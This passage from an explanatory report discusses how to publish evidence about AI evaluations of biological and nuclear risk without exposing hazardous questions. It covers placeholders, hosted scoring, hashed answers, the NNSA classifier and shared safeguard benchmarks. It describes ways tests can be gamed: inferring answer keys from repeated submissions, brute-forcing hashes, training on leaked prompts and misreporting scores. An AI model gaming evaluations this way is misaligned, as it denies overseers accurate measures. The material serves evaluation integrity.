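The value of an attestation depends on what it covers. Readers learn very little from "We have seen the questions", but "We read all 200 questions, and the printed example is easier than most" lets them allow for a misleading example. Either statement reveals almost nothing to an attacker, although the third party becomes another organisation that could leak the questions. An attestation also doesn't guarantee a good test. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could satisfy every criterion with a badly designed test if it described the test properly.

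### Placeholders, headings and harmless substitutes

An author can also publish the questions with the sensitive names removed. The B3 dataset comes in three versions:

- One names a specific bacterium and place wherever a prompt calls for them.
- Another replaces every bacterium with the same generic label but keeps the places.
- The most general version uses generic labels for both, and users fill in their own choices.

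How much a placeholder hides depends on the question. "Who can approve a loan from [Museum X] at short notice?" is as useful to a thief as the original, because the thief can insert any museum. "Why does the alarm at [Museum X] ignore the skylight?" is much safer than the original, because readers don't know which museum has the flaw. But nobody can answer it without the name, so it no longer works as a test.

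B3's labels are closer to the loan question because they are meant to work with any bacterium a tester chooses. They hide which bacteria the authors had in mind but reveal the tasks and how they fit together. Their main advantage is probably that testers can try the same prompts with different bacteria. With this version, outsiders could check nearly everything about the test, but an attacker could also learn nearly as much as from the original.

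A taxonomy without prompts reveals much less. Outsiders can see whether the test omits an important topic and can write their own questions under each heading, but they can't tell whether the withheld questions are any good. A published taxonomy can also make decisions about secrecy more consistent. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* lists two ways SecureBio decides that material is too hazardous for a public report. One is to check whether it falls within the set of BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, and the other is to consult outside experts. A fixed reference like this should help prevent the most cautious reviewer from deciding every case.

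Harmless counterpart questions do the most to let outsiders check a test, because authors can publish them in full. WMDP relied on this approach, and companies also use it for more open-ended tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 lists a test of complex questions about engineering harmless biological systems. For Mythos 5.1, the company had five biologists work with AI experts for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists outside the field, which suggests that the model made up for much of the expertise the non-specialists lacked. Anthropic could describe the task openly because it was defensive.

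A model may do better or worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones, which Ackerman and colleagues argued in defence of naming real pathogens. There is usually less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common harmless microbe, but there may be more about its history as a weapon. An author can test several models privately on both kinds of question and publish how closely the scores match, as the WMDP paper did.

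### Scores without the questions

Under hosted scoring, one organisation keeps the test, runs it on other people's models and returns the results. Outsiders can compare models on the same set of realistic questions without seeing the questions.

SecureBio doesn't give AI developers the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only overall statistics, so that they can't identify individual tasks and train for them. It shares some tasks with nobody, and adds "canary strings", unique pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find. If it removes anything from a public report, it says whether the removal affects the conclusions. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

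The public still has to trust the host. Some companies cover SecureBio's costs, though it discloses this and never accepts funding that depends on the results. Hosting also doesn't completely hide the prompts, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers and the developer could in principle record them. SecureBio forbids companies to train on the prompts. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the host can run its own copy.

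Exact scores can also reveal the answers if the people being tested have the questions. Suppose someone takes a multiple-choice test of 300 questions with four options each, then changes one answer and resubmits. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. If the score stays the same, both are wrong, and trying a third option shows which of the remaining two is right. At most 600 further submissions reveal the entire answer key. Limiting submissions would prevent this, and rounding scores to the nearest five percentage points would make it much harder, because one question is worth only a third of a percentage point.

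Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, discusses the same weakness while proposing a test that anyone can score without a host.

### Public questions with hashed answers

Bricman's method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. For a test, the published string is

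$$h = H(\text{question} \,\Vert\, \text{answer})$$

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the two texts are joined together. Including the question forces an attacker to start again for each one.

Bricman would have several experts and an auditor build the test in four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
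2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they feel confident about and return only hashes.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers.

Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches. Even the auditor never sees the answers.

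The method works only if each answer is unambiguous and hard to guess. "Eighteen hours" and "18 hours" produce different hashes, so a model could be right and still score zero. An attacker can also hash every plausible answer until one matches. To slow this down, Bricman suggests a hash designed to take about a minute on one processor core. Trying 10,000 candidates would then take about a week on one core, but only 100 minutes on 100 cores. If the question is how many hours the bakery's dough rises, and the answer is a whole number up to 48, one core can try every possibility in 48 minutes. An attacker can also use an AI model to rank the candidates and try the most likely ones first.

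Hashing also doesn't stop a developer from lying about its score. And it doesn't work for a refusal test that has no answer key, because there is nothing to hash.

The more basic problem is that every question is public. Hashing reduces the data hazard in the answers, but if the hazard lies in the selection of questions, publishing a hashed test is as dangerous as publishing the questions alone. Bricman acknowledges that the questions could be an attention hazard, and that conspicuously hiding the answers might encourage people to look for them.

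Bricman considers adding many less sensitive questions as false leads. But if only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% while missing all of them. Bricman also considers encrypting the later questions with a key made from the answers to the earlier ones, so that only someone who already knows a good deal can read on. This would protect most of the questions, but the first batch would attract all the attention. The test would also be fragile, because if the key required ten correct answers and a model had a 90% chance of getting each one, the model would unlock the next batch only 35% of the time.

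### What a nuclear agency shared with Anthropic

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because many of the relevant facts are legally secret, so a company can't simply hire experts to write realistic questions. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. According to the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and the agency gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance".

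In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a safeguard based on this testing. After NNSA staff had spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples that the agency supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the agency its users' conversations.

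The indicators are a good substitute for sensitive questions because a filter only has to recognise a dangerous conversation, not take part in it. A leaked list of indicators would show people what to avoid saying, but the agency could revise it, which it can't do with the physics of a weapon.

Outsiders haven't seen the indicators or the test prompts, but they can still learn something from the published results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so about 80 were harmless. With only 80 harmless prompts tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would be a serious problem in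 real use, where almost every conversation is harmless. The classifier did flag some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East, which Anthropic says a further review step correctly cleared. It also caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater" and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This objection is too strong if a model can piece together something sensitive from public sources, the same concern that led governments to classify compilations. But outsiders can't tell whether Claude can do this, because the NNSA's test results are secret.

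The arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and a government. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that by March the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company. By October, Anthropic was announcing new federal agreements on its *Partnerships* page. This suggests that relations had improved, but not necessarily that the nuclear work had continued.

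### A cheesemakers' guild decides what to publish

Suppose retired members of a cheesemakers' guild write 200 questions about why batches of the guild's blue cheese fail. The guild wants to show the public how well AI models answer questions about the craft, without helping a rival dairy copy the cheese. Ninety of the questions are about ripening, the stage where most attempts to copy the cheese go wrong. The guild considers one release at a time.

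| Possible release | What outsiders could check | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The number of questions, who wrote and graded them, and the scores of models and cheesemakers | The margin of error and the fairness of the comparison | Which model gives the best advice |
| 2. The headings, such as milk, salting and ripening | Whether the test omits a stage | Very little, because any cheese book lists the stages |
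| 3. The number of questions under each heading | Whether the test is lopsided | That ripening is the bottleneck |
| 4. One example question | The style and rough difficulty | Whatever the question takes for granted |
| 5. Fifty similar questions about cheddar, with answers | Any model's score on those questions | Nothing about the blue cheese |
| 6. Scores for any model that a developer submits | How models compare on the real test | How good each newly tested model is |
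| 7. All 200 questions, with hashed answers | Almost everything | Where the guild expects failures, and many of the answers |
| 8. A food laboratory's statement after reading all 200 | Whether the guild's other claims are true, if they trust the laboratory | Almost nothing, unless the laboratory leaks |

The guild accepts the first two. A reader can work out from the number of questions alone that a score of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The guild rejects the third because the counts reveal the bottleneck, and asks the laboratory to judge the balance instead.

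The example question is harder to choose. The guild's first choice is "We pierced the wheels on day nine, but there were no blue veins by week five. Was the cave too dry?" If the guild blacks out "day nine", a rival still learns that veins should appear by week five and that dry air may prevent them. If it blacks out those details too, readers can't judge how hard the question is. The guild therefore prints a question about a fault that textbooks already describe, and says that the question is easier than average.

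The guild publishes the cheddar questions so that anyone can test a model on them, and it reports how ten models scored on both sets. It also offers to score new models and give rounded results. It rejects hashed answers because they would require publishing all 200 questions, and a rival could test 300 common causes of failure against the hashes in five hours on one core. The laboratory reads the full set and confirms that the example is easier than average and that the reported scores are correct. Outsiders still can't repeat the main test, but they have several ways to catch a misleading claim about it.

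### Shared benchmarks for safeguards

If every developer made such choices separately, outsiders could judge each test but couldn't compare the models. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to address this and related problems. It recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. Companies should also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards for each major way a model is offered, because its protections may differ between platforms. The other recommendations cover strengthening safeguards as models improve, reassessing them after new findings, and giving vetted scientists wider access with oversight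 to compensate.

A shared benchmark doesn't have to be public. A host could publish the harmless prompts and run the dangerous ones for every company, including small developers that can't afford their own experts.

Reporting results by category is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because a detailed breakdown would reveal weak spots like the theme that BioTIER left unnamed. Broad categories would be a reasonable compromise. Suppose a model refuses 360 of 400 dangerous prompts, and the 40 failures are all the prompts in a single theme. A breakdown by theme would show a refusal rate of zero for that theme and so identify the gap. With four categories of 100 prompts each, the public would see a refusal rate of 60% in one category and 100% in the others, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

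The host could give the detailed results to the developer immediately and publish them later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A set period would also provide a date for publishing flaws that nobody ever fixes in open-weight models.
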